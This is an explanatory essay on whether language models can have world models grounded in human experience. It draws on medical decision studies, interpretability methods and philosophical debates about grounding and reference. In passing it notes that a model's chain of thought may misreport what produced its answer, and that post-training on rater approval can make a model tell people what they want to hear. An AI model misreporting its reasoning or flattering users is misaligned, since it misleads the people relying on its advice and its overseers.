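# Can language models have a world model grounded in human experience, and can we accept AI decisions we do not fully understand?

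## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then trained further to answer questions, reason and act. It learns mostly from human writing. It has no human senses and has not been shown to have human feelings, yet people now consult such models on matters where sensation and feeling matter a great deal. Using them in medicine, for example, raises both a problem about knowledge (can writing alone supply a usable picture of the world?) and a problem about trust (may people act on a decision that nobody can fully trace?).

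Hip impingement is a misfit between the ball and the socket of the hip that causes pain and stiffness. Surgeons can operate on it or manage it without an operation, and the choice depends heavily on the doctor's experience. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models would choose the treatment that patients had actually received. It used the records of 26 patients at one Chinese hospital, half of whom had undergone surgery, and the models chose "surgical" or "conservative" for each. Given only the written report of the MRI scan, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the actual treatment in 14 cases, close to the 13 expected from random guessing. When it was also given the written medical record, including complaints, examination findings, the response to earlier treatment and occupation, GPT-5 matched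 23. The other three models matched between 11 and 16.

With only 26 patients, a single case changes a model's score by almost four percentage points, so the figures are weak evidence about how good any of these models is. The example matters here because GPT-5 had never seen one of these patients, moved a hip joint or felt one hurt, and nobody can work out from the network the whole computation that led to the answer "surgical".

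This case raises at least five questions. Is the model's representation of the hip about actual hips, or only about which words tend to appear together? Is it accurate enough to use? Is it organized around concepts that doctors and patients share? Can a surgeon understand how the model reached its recommendation? If she cannot, should she accept it?

Answering one of these questions leaves the next one open. A picture can be about the hip and still be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that a representation must be capable of error. They give the example of a frog's nerve cell that fires at flies and occasionally at bees. If the cell represented whatever made it fire, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Accuracy does not guarantee shared concepts either, since a network might sort hips correctly using a combination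 of cues for which doctors have no word. Nor do shared concepts make a decision easy to follow. Surgeons use every heading in the patient record, but they may still be unable to tell which headings most affected the decision.

Being able to follow the reasoning behind a decision does not settle whether to accept it either. Suppose a rule recommended surgery for patients with employee health insurance and no surgery for everybody else. Anyone can follow that rule, but no patient should have to accept it. By the study's count of patients' insurance, it would have matched 16 of the 26 treatments, as many as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched when given both the scan report and the record. Nothing suggests that Gemini used such a rule, and the difference in insurance between the groups could easily be chance.

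"Accurate" also needs care, because in these studies it usually means agreement with what some doctors did. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, with web search, against a hospital team's management of 86 patients. The two agreed on 85.8% of surgical decisions and on every decision about radiotherapy and hormone treatment. The perfect agreement was partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers set the reference answers for those treatments from international guidelines and prompted the model to apply the same guidelines. They rightly warn that agreement does not prove a recommendation correct and that disagreement does not prove it wrong.

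### How a model comes by its answers

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network computes the probability of every possible next token given the ones before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. When the network gives the actual next token too low a probability, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are the numerical strengths of its connections. Developers repeat this over text that often runs to trillions of words.

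The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer recalculates the vector using information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" comes to carry information about "class". These changing vectors are the model's internal activity. We can picture each one as a point in a space with many dimensions, where a difference such as singular versus plural may correspond to a direction.

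Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the conclusion that a system built this way only predicts words, because it mistakes the training objective for a full account of what the system does. Text is full of actions and their outcomes, as Zhu points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), and a network that predicts such text well may learn something about how actions lead to outcomes. Zhu adds that pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches of time. Only tests can settle whether the result counts as a world model, which is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and on which the system's success depends.

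After pretraining, a model continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers make it usable through post-training, in which they train it further on example conversations, then on people's rankings of competing answers, and increasingly on rewards for getting a task right. Human judgement therefore enters the training through both the people who wrote the text and the people who ranked the answers.

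The most advanced models also learn in post-training to produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each written step becomes input for the next, which lets the model solve problems that need more consecutive steps than a single pass through its layers allows. The chain of thought may not describe what actually produced the answer, although it looks like a record of reasoning and a surgeon might well read it as one. Its accuracy as a record has to be checked separately. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, and in which models even did better after training on nonsensical steps.

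Much of the philosophical debate developed around systems that had only text. The classic worry is that a learner with only a dictionary can connect words to other words but never to things. This worry applies less well to many current systems. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) describes systems that take in images, sound and video, work from camera feeds or screenshots, and use other software as tools. Rewards can then depend on the outcome of a whole series of actions. For instance, *MRC-MMAgent* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on fairly small models that search for information and inspect pictures. The task includes determining whether the visual evidence is sufficient before answering. On one set of image questions, its larger version scored 61.3%, against 56.2% for a rival of the same size. Zhu reports that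 other developers train models directly on records of interaction so that they better predict the effects of a given action.

A model that has those abilities may not use them in a given decision. GPT-5 accepts images, but in the hip study it received a radiologist's description of the scan instead of the image. According to the survey, converting images to text loses spatial detail.

### Reading internal activity, and changing it

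Researchers have two main ways to study a model's internal activity rather than only its answers. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from that activity. To test whether a model keeps track of grammatical number, for example, researchers collect sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are old", where the subject is plural but the noun nearest the verb is singular, and record the model's vectors at some layer. They train the probe to sort these vectors into singular and plural, then test it on new sentences. If it sorts those well too, the vectors contain information about grammatical number.

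*Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses that information can be readable in a model's activity without having any causal connection to its output. To test for a connection, researchers need an intervention, which means deliberately changing the internal activity to see whether the model's behaviour also changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, carried one out on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain under the right ribs and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The question didn't mention preeclampsia, but patterns of activity that the researchers had linked to it appeared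 in the model. When they suppressed those patterns, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis represented in its activity.

Interventions can also reveal an unintended influence on a model's output. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied a small open model that made 94% of its invented multiple sclerosis patients women, compared with about 76% of real patients in American studies. When they copied in the model's internal activity from the sentence "The patient is Male", the invented patients became men and little else in the text changed. Similar interventions affected the model's predictions of who was at risk of depression. However, the copied activity reliably switched the patient's gender only at twice its natural strength or more,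 so the result shows that the pattern can steer the output but is weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary use.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) concludes that the best direction for reading a concept need not be the best one for changing behaviour. The reason is mathematical. Let Δμ be the difference between the average vector for plural subjects and the average for singular ones, and let Σ describe how the vectors vary within each group. A standard linear probe reads along Σ⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to directions where the vectors vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The group averages differ along Δμ, which is generally a different direction.

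Millière and Buckner describe how probing and intervention can be used together to examine a mistake, which bears on whether a model's internal states represent anything. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe detects "plural" in the internal activity, and shifting that activity towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is some evidence that the model had represented the subject wrongly and that this caused the error. They call this evidence defeasible and add that judging the state to be wrong requires a theory of what it is supposed to represent.

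These methods still reveal only a small part of how a model works. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that theirs gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. Both methods also require access to a model's internals, which is why Ahsan and colleagues worked with an open model, and why a hospital that consults GPT-5 can't use either method on it.

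### Four things "human experience" can mean

A patient with a bad hip has sensations, such as an ache in the groin after an hour in a chair. She has feelings about her condition, such as fear of the operation or weariness after months of exercises. She also has practical dealings with things, in which she acts and finds out what happens, as when she learns which stairs she can manage. Her surgeon has them too, as when turning the leg to find where it stops. Admission notes, scan reports, textbooks and other people's accounts of the same complaint form the written record of all this.

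People who say that a language model "lacks human experience" usually mean sensations or feelings, while people who say that it is "built on human experience" mean the record of that experience, so both can be right. A camera gives a model some of the input that eyes receive, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything. Tools and rewards bring a model closer to practical dealings with the world, though much of what current agents deal with is software.

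In the hip study, GPT-5 had only the written record to go on. Two researchers had reorganized the doctors' free notes under fixed headings and put symptoms into a standard vocabulary for pain. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this loses cues doctors pick up from loosely written notes, from the images and from talking to the patient. GPT-5's improvement from 14 matches to 23 therefore came from words about the patients' condition. We can't tell how much of it came from words about pain, because the model received age, occupation and examination findings at the same time.

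The third patient in the surgical group tests these distinctions well. Given only the scan report, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4 all recommended surgery. The patient had surgery, and an independent assessment confirmed that it was necessary. When the models were also given the medical record, all three switched to recommending conservative treatment. Fan and colleagues trace DeepSeek-R1's conservative advice to a rule that hip surgeons know well, that a narrowed joint space counts against keyhole surgery. The rule concerns real hips, is generally sound, and can be followed by any surgeon. But this patient's narrowing was mild, and Fan and colleagues suspect that the surgeons gave weight to things the record captured poorly or not at all, such as how bad the pain was and what the doctor and patient had said to each other.

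However, the rule does not explain why the models changed their recommendation. The scan report already mentioned the narrowing when the same models recommended an operation. Something in the added record caused the change, perhaps the patient's age, but we cannot tell which detail it was by studying only the models' answers.

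## What connects a model's words to the world

The rule about narrowed joints is about real hips because the surgeons who worked it out had examined them. The language models in the hip study had never examined a hip, which raises the question of whether the word "hip" is about hips when a model writes it, or whether only the reader connects the two. Philosophers use "grounding" to mean whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about.

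A simpler sentence makes the disagreements easier to see: "The stove is hot." Suppose that a text-only model writes it after a user types that a burner has been on for ten minutes. A model with a camera writes it after receiving a picture of a glowing burner. A parrot says it because its owner says it every morning. The sceptical argument about the text-only model runs as follows:

1. A word or an internal state has meaning only if something links it to a thing outside language.
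2. Text contains only words and the links among words.
3. A system that learns only from text can acquire only what the text contains.
4. Therefore such a system acquires no links to things, and its words have no meaning beyond what readers give them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Where the argument comes from

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he matches the shapes against the rulebook and hands back other shapes, which the people take for a native speaker's answers. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since he runs the program without understanding Chinese. Some critics replied that the room as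 a whole understands Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, leave the room and still understand no Chinese. Others proposed giving the computer a camera and a robot body. He answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as more symbols to look up.

The Chinese Room argument gives a reason not to treat good answers as proof of understanding, but it is less helpful for working out what is missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) set the argument aside in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, partly because Searle doesn't explain what he means by "understanding".

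In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could have meaning without anyone interpreting them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they refer to. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher the dictionary as a codebreaker would, but a learner with no language would have no known words to start from.

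Harnad was writing about classical AI programs, which work on symbols by explicit rules. He thought a machine could solve the problem by connecting a few elementary symbols to its own ability to tell things apart by their appearance, and then learning the rest from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" by hearing that a zebra is a striped horse. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found that a reader would need to know only about 1% of a dictionary's words beforehand, because those are enough to define all the others. On Harnad's view, a text-only system has no link to the world for even that small set of words.

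Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. In their story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

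The octopus story contains a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. The prediction looks weak now, because current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. But the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a language model has read a great deal about bears. The claim about meaning doesn't depend on the prediction. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. Intents usually concern things outside language. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so they argue that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn the pairs.

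### Five things called "grounding"

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five uses of it, which the stove can illustrate:

- Referential grounding connects a representation of a stove to stoves.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects the word "stove" to representations of sensing and moving, such as the look of a glowing burner or the movement of pulling a hand away.
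- Relational grounding connects the word to other words, so that "hot" excludes "cold" and "stove" goes with "kitchen".
- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same stove.
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of facts, such as a database of appliance manuals.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, by ruling out the alternatives. Linking the word "stove" to a stored image of a stove connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image of stoves. The image might resemble stoves, but then the resemblance, rather than the link, would connect the word to them. Linking words to other words doesn't explain what they refer to either, except perhaps in a few cases such as "and", whose whole meaning may lie in the inferences it permits. Two speakers can agree on which stove they mean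 only if their thoughts are already about stoves. Linking the model to a database doesn't help, because a database entry about stoves needs grounding as much as the model does.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts this elimination but still considers the problem unsolved, arguing that language gives a model concepts about grounding rather than grounding itself. Harnad's objection is different. By sensorimotor grounding he means the ability to pick out actual stoves and deal with them, which connects a system to the world, rather than only a link between a word and an image stored in the same system.

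### Information and selection

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A model's internal state must have the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Information in this sense comes from causes. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. But smoke does not represent fire, because it has no function and cannot misrepresent anything. Selection makes error possible by producing things with functions. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it, so a heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function. Similarly, evolution kept some cells in the visual part of the brain because they responded to edges. When such a cell fires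 and there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene. Learning within a lifetime can select in the same way, and the theory extends this to the training of a network.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models meet the requirement about information because text carries information about the world as well as links among words. People who had burned their fingers on stoves wrote about it, so stoves are among the causes of the patterns in their writing. Even word order reflects some of the world's structure. In "I came, I saw, I conquered", the clauses follow the order of the events. The causal chain from stove to model is indirect, but so are many of the chains that connect people's thoughts to things. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts about it are still about uranium.

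The requirement about selection is harder to meet. Pretraining does not directly reward truth. If a training document says that lit stoves are cold, the network does better by predicting "cold". Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish the immediate function of predicting tokens from an ultimate function that prediction might serve, such as describing the world accurately. They look for the ultimate function mainly in post-training.

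People rank a model's answers partly on factual accuracy. A separate program, called a reward model, learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Whether "the stove is hot" is accurate depends on the stove, so this stage favours internal states that help the model describe stoves accurately. Those states acquire the function of carrying information about stoves, and they can have this function even if the model is sometimes wrong. When the model describes a lit stove as cold, that function makes the answer a misrepresentation rather than just an unusual string of words.

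They make a more cautious case for pretraining alone. People can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways, so a network that has to predict all those descriptions can save capacity by representing the situation itself. Training would then favor internal states that track the situation. They expect this only in limited domains, and their best example is a small network trained on board-game moves, whose internal activity tracked the board. They also suggest that a few worked examples in a prompt can set a standard of accuracy for a task, though that standard lasts only while the prompt is in use.

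The argument from post-training has a weak point, which is that raters reward answers they believe to be accurate, even when they are mistaken. Suppose they all think that a glass cooktop is cold once it stops glowing. Post-training would then favour the answer "cold" for a surface that can still burn someone. It would be unclear whether post-training had selected for states that track temperature or states that track what raters think about temperature. These two descriptions predict different behaviour, because a model that tracks approval will tell people what they want to hear. The distinction therefore matters here, although Coelho Mollo and Millière regard philosophers' worries about pinning down a state's exact content as misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific, explanatory theories. The difficulty is smaller where developers reward a model for a result that a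 machine can check, such as a program that runs correctly, but few statements about stoves can be checked this way.

Another objection is that the two conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper for a philosophy blog, pointed out that engineers also choose the internal states of ordinary industrial controllers because those states guide successful behaviour. An oven thermostat would seem to qualify too. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière make only the modest claim that some of a model's internal states are about things in the world. They do not claim that the model understands anything, has a mind or performs speech acts, and they compare its states to the brain's edge detectors, which represent edges without knowing what an edge is.

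### Why a camera or a body may add nothing

If selection matters this much, what a system was trained to do matters more than what equipment it has. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are unnecessary if post-training on text can provide that grounding. CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and captions, is their example of why images are insufficient. It is trained to tell whether a given caption belongs with a given picture. The scene itself never determines whether its answer is right, so its states may represent only patterns in pixels and captions.

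SayCan connects a language model to a robot body. The model turns "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moves the robot. The developers did not train the model any further on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's successes and failures did not change the model. Attaching the robot therefore did not change what, if anything, the model's word "apple" referred to.

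Developers of newer robot models such as RT-2 instead train one network to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements that achieve the goal. Training preserves a state that tracks the apple's position because it helps the robot reach the apple. In their later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics as a recent example and call such systems the most interesting ones now. Their claim about bodies is better read as saying that acting in the world grounds a model's states when the results feed back into its training, not that bodies don't matter.

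### Borrowed reference

One defense of the text-only model needs no theory about its internal states. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that a name refers through its history. Someone names a baby, and other people pick up the name and pass it on to people who will never meet its bearer. A speaker who learns the name this way refers to that person even if most of what she believes about him is false. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart.

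Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). If speakers can refer to things they have never seen and couldn't recognize, then a model's inability to recognize a stove does not show that its word "stove" fails to refer. The people who wrote its training data used the word to talk about stoves, and a model that learns from their use may join the chain. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Mandelkern and Linzen deny that text holds only links among words, but they think a word is connected to the world by its history and not by any state of the network.

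The parrot is a problem for this view because its "stove" also comes from someone who was talking about stoves. A chain of that kind therefore isn't enough by itself. Kripke also required that whoever picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she has broken the chain. Defenders of borrowed reference therefore have to argue either that a language model has something like this intention, or that some weaker kind of membership in the language community is enough. Unlike a parrot, a model uses "stove" as other speakers do, accepts corrections and draws the usual inferences. The two sides disagree about whether that amounts to membership.

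Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raise a different difficulty in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They examine the view that language models are a technology for passing on culture, like printing presses, and that their output means something only because the original human text did. This view can explain much of what models write, including new sentences made of old words. But models can also coin names. Suppose a user asks a model to name her stove, and it writes "Old Ember" and later "Old Ember is probably still hot". Nobody has used that name for that stove before, so the model can't have borrowed its reference from human text. If the name still refers to her stove, something other than past use must connect them.

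Lederman and Mahowald point out that the puzzle would go away if the model had beliefs and intentions, since speakers with intentions can name things. They take this as some evidence that models have such attitudes, at least on theories that attribute attitudes to anything whose behavior those attitudes help explain. A simpler answer for the stove case is that the user's own intention may have attached the name, since she described the stove and asked for one. That answer works less well for a model that runs unattended in a company's software, finds a fault nobody has noticed and names it in its notes before anyone reads them.

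### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning doesn't require a link to things. Many meaningful words refer to nothing. People know what unicorns are, for example, although there are none. Piantadosi and Hill adopt conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. On this view, understanding "hot" is largely the ability to infer from "the stove is hot" that you shouldn't touch it, that it was switched on and that the pan will heat up. Language models make such inferences reliably, and the relations among their internal states may resemble those among ours.

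The theory has a well-known difficulty, for which Putnam gave a short proof in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Let I be the ordinary interpretation of English, so that I("stove") is the set of stoves and I("hot") is the set of hot things. Now take a rule π that swaps things in the world one for one, for example each stove with a different pebble, and leaves everything else alone. Define a new interpretation I* by applying π to every set:

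I*(w) = {π(x) : x ∈ I(w)}

Relations and names change in the same way. A thing x belongs to I("hot") exactly when π(x) belongs to I*("hot"), so a sentence is true under I* exactly when it is true under I. Every valid inference stays valid, yet "stove" refers to pebbles under I*. The relations among sentences, even together with which sentences are true, therefore do not determine what any word refers to.

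Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they don't make reference a condition of meaning. It is harder to accept for anyone who uses "the stove is hot" as a warning, because the warning has to be about the stove. Another response is to include links to perception and action in conceptual roles, so that the role of "stove" involves recognizing stoves and keeping one's hands off them. Pebbles would then no longer fit, but apparently a text-only model wouldn't either. Conceptual role is most convincing as an account of words like "and", where Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept it, and least convincing for names of ordinary objects.

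### What the sceptics answer

Harnad returned to the subject in *Language Writ Large* (2025). He accepts that words can pass on grounding, so a reader who knows what horses and stripes are can learn what a zebra is from a description. But he denies that every word can be grounded this way. Descriptions of other people's experience help a reader who has already connected some words to things through her own senses and actions. For a system with no such words, he thinks, the descriptions only connect words to other words, as a dictionary does.

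The person in the uranium example has never seen uranium, but she has handled metal, felt heat and been ill, and she understands the explanation of uranium through words for such things. A text-only model has no comparable starting point, and Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call its complete dependence on other people's words a substantial difference from the biological case. They would add that this difference affects how the model's states came to be about uranium, not whether they are about it. That reply works if information and selection are enough for reference. Harnad thinks they are not, so the uranium example can't settle his disagreement with them.

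*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. Its diagram shows two routes from a person's question to a claim about the world. On the human route, the person consults written content and interprets it. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model computes an output, and the person interprets that output, turning strings of words into claims. The diagram also has an arrow from people to the world that represents direct experience, and the model's route has no such arrow.

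They then define success in terms of human knowledge. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable content, and let P_AI(h) be the set of claims in the model's output. The output is sound when P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h). If someone asks what photosynthesis needs, "light and carbon dioxide" is sound although it leaves out water, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the reliable content doesn't support it. The model succeeds when its claims stay within what people have already connected to the world. Floridi and colleagues hold that a model that writes "Paris is the capital of France" has learned that people write this sentence, but has not learned the fact.

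The diagram illustrates Floridi and colleagues' position but doesn't prove it. The model's route has no arrow to the world because they didn't draw one. Coelho Mollo and Millière would draw one from stoves, through the people who wrote about stoves, to the text and the model. Floridi and colleagues also count reading other people's documents among the ways a person connects the word "Paris" to the city, so they need to explain why reading can't do the same for a model. Their explanation is that a person also has senses, a body and a place in a community where others can ask her for reasons. This is close to Harnad's view, with a requirement of accountability added. Both sides in effect agree that the model's connection to the world runs through people, but they disagree about whether a connection inherited this way is the model's own. Floridi and colleagues write that "inheritance is not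 possession", but on Kripke's account of names, inheriting a reference is the normal way to have one.

The last sceptical argument is about speakers' intentions. Paul Grice proposed in *Meaning* (1957) that to mean something by an utterance is to intend to produce an effect in a hearer, such as a belief, partly by getting the hearer to recognize that intention. A cook who says "the stove is hot" wants you to believe it, partly because you recognize that she wants you to. If a language model has no intentions, then on this account it means nothing by its sentences, even when they are accurate. Bender and Koller also include the speaker's intention in their definition of meaning.

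Many electric stoves have a warning lamp that stays on while the surface is hot. The lamp has no intentions, but a cook who sees it learns that the surface is hot. A follower of Grice can say that the lamp means something only because the manufacturer intended it as a warning. That answer is harder to give when a language model writes that a stove is hot, because its developers intended it to be accurate in general and had no intention about that sentence or that stove. So either the developers' general intention is enough, or the model has intentions, or nobody meant anything by the sentence. Even if nobody meant anything by it, the sentence would still have its ordinary meaning in English, and a state inside the model could still carry information about stoves. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend only the claim about internal states and the outputs they help produce, so the argument from intentions,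 which concerns acts of speech, doesn't refute them.

### Three speakers and one stove

The table applies each view to "the stove is hot".

| View | Text-only model | Model with a camera | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | Understands nothing | Understands nothing, since images are further symbols | Doesn't understand the English sentence |
| Harnad's grounding by senses and action | Not grounded | Grounded only if it can also pick out stoves and deal with them | The bird may recognize stoves, but the phrase has no link to that ability |
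| Information and selection | About stoves, if post-training rewarded accuracy | The same, and the camera alone is not enough | About heat only if someone trained the bird to say it when the stove is hot |
| Borrowed reference | Refers, if the model counts as part of the language community | The same | Doesn't refer, although the phrase came from a speaker |
| Conceptual role | Has meaning as far as the model draws the right inferences | The same | Has none, because the bird infers nothing from the phrase |
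| Getting round the problem | The reader supplies the meaning | Outside the analysis, which covers models of text | Repeats without understanding |
| Speaker intentions | Tells nobody anything, unless the model has intentions | The same | Has no intention of reporting the heat |

The camera is not decisive by itself on any of these views, but it clearly changes the evidence available to the model. If someone had turned the stove off an hour earlier, the picture would be different and the model could write something else. The text-only model's only information about this particular stove comes from the user's message, so if the message is wrong, the model's sentence will probably be wrong too. A sentence can therefore be about a stove and still be a poor guide to whether the stove is safe to touch.

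The entries in the parrot's column depend more on its training than on anything special to birds. Suppose its owner had given it a nut whenever it said "the stove is hot" beside a hot stove, and nothing when the stove was cold. On the view that requires information and selection, some state in the bird would then have the function of tracking heat. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a parrot's phrases may carry some meaning, though typically not their English meaning. This bird's phrase might mean something closer to "I can get a nut now".

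The same mismatch could exist between a language model's states and its words. In their later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of these states may match human concepts badly or not at all, because the pressures that shaped them were so different from those that shaped ours. A state that we label "hot" might track the situations in which people write warnings. Something is usually hot in those situations, but a dark glass cooktop can be hot without anyone in the training text having warned about it.

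## How much human experience is recorded in human writing

If a model learns about stoves only from what people have written, its picture of a stove can contain only what they wrote and what follows from it. Language models now also learn from images, tools and rewards, but they still learn mostly from writing. The amount of human experience that people have written down therefore largely determines how good a model's picture of the world can be.

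*Generative Emergent Communication* (Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a society's language encodes a shared picture of the world, built from its speakers' experience, and that a language model reconstructs this picture from text. The paper calls this the collective world model hypothesis.

### From many people's experience to one model

Taniguchi and colleagues distinguish two types of world model. A Type 1 model is what one creature learns from its own sensing and moving, and it lets the creature predict what will happen next. A cyclist's model of her own bicycle, for example, includes how far she can lean in a bend. A Type 2 model is organized knowledge about things and their relations that needn't come from any one person's experience, like the contents of a road atlas. It is puzzling how text-only language models could have either type, because they have no body to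 build a Type 1 model with and no view of the world to base a Type 2 model on. Taniguchi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' knowledge only looks objective, and that it pools the Type 1 models of a great many people.

The process has four steps:

1. Each person senses and acts, and forms internal states that help her predict what comes next. Let z^k stand for the states of person number k.
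2. People who talk to one another settle on words for what they have experienced. Call the resulting language m.
3. Some of that language survives as text, which Taniguchi and colleagues compare to a fossil record.
4. A language model learns to predict the text. When it reads a sentence, it then forms an internal state of its own, z_LM.

People encode their experience in language, and the model infers its own states from that language. The chain is {z^k} → m → z_LM, where {z^k} contains the states of everyone in the society, m represents the language, and z_LM represents the model's states.

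People come to share words for their experiences even though nobody can observe another person's experience. Taniguchi and colleagues explain this with a naming game. Two agents look at the same object, and one proposes a name. The listener compares how well the proposed name and her current name fit her own internal state. If the new name fits better, she adopts it. If it fits half as well, she adopts it half the time. Then they swap roles. Repeating the game amounts to a standard statistical sampling method, and the names settle roughly as they would if one mind had both agents' observations.

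In simulations that Taniguchi and colleagues cite, an agent formed categories more easily when its partner had a sense the agent lacked. They also cite an experiment in which the acceptance rule predicted how often human players took up a partner's name. These results make it plausible that people can use words to pass on some of what they have sensed. But the results come from small games, and Taniguchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether real conversation works this way.

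They claim only that the model recovers the geometry of people's concepts, meaning which ones lie close together and in what directions they differ, and not that it recovers what any person felt or saw. Early word models had a similar geometry. Subtracting the vector for "UK" from the one for "London" and adding the one for "France" gave a vector close to "Paris".

A standard result in information theory sets a limit on any chain of this form. Let I(A; B) be the amount that knowing B tells you about A. If the model's states depend on people's states only through language, then

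I({z^k}; z_LM) ≤ I({z^k}; m)

So no amount of training on people's language will recover the parts of their experience that the language doesn't carry. The inequality sets an upper limit on what a model can recover, but doesn't show that a model gets close to it. Taniguchi and colleagues' argument doesn't establish their claim that the model's structure "necessarily mirrors" the structure of people's states, because a network can also predict text from writing habits that match nothing in experience, such as listing a recipe's ingredients before its steps. How much of z_LM reflects experience and how much reflects such habits is an empirical question, and Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for the hypothesis remains limited. They add that their framework doesn't fully account for how people use language in context, and may not capture how languages change over generations.

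### What distances between towns leave open

Suppose you know only that Ashby is 3 km from Brook, Brook is 4 km from Crane, and Ashby is 5 km from Crane. You can work out the exact shape and size of the triangle they form. It has a right angle at Brook, because 3² + 4² = 5², and an area of 6 square kilometres. But you can't work out where in the country it is, which way it points, or its handedness (whether someone travelling from Ashby through Brook to Crane turns left or right).

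Now fix two of the towns on a map, with Ashby at (0, 0) and Brook at (3, 0). Crane's coordinates must satisfy

x² + y² = 25 and (x − 3)² + y² = 16

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 3, and then y² = 16. Crane is therefore at (3, 4) or (3, −4), and both positions fit the distances. Choosing between them requires a different kind of fact, such as that Crane is north of Brook.

Researchers who compare neural networks usually ignore the same differences deliberately. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes methods that treat two networks' representations as the same if shifting, rescaling, rotating or reflecting one yields the other. Two networks can place "dog" at different points in their internal spaces and still have the same structure, as long as their tables of distances match.

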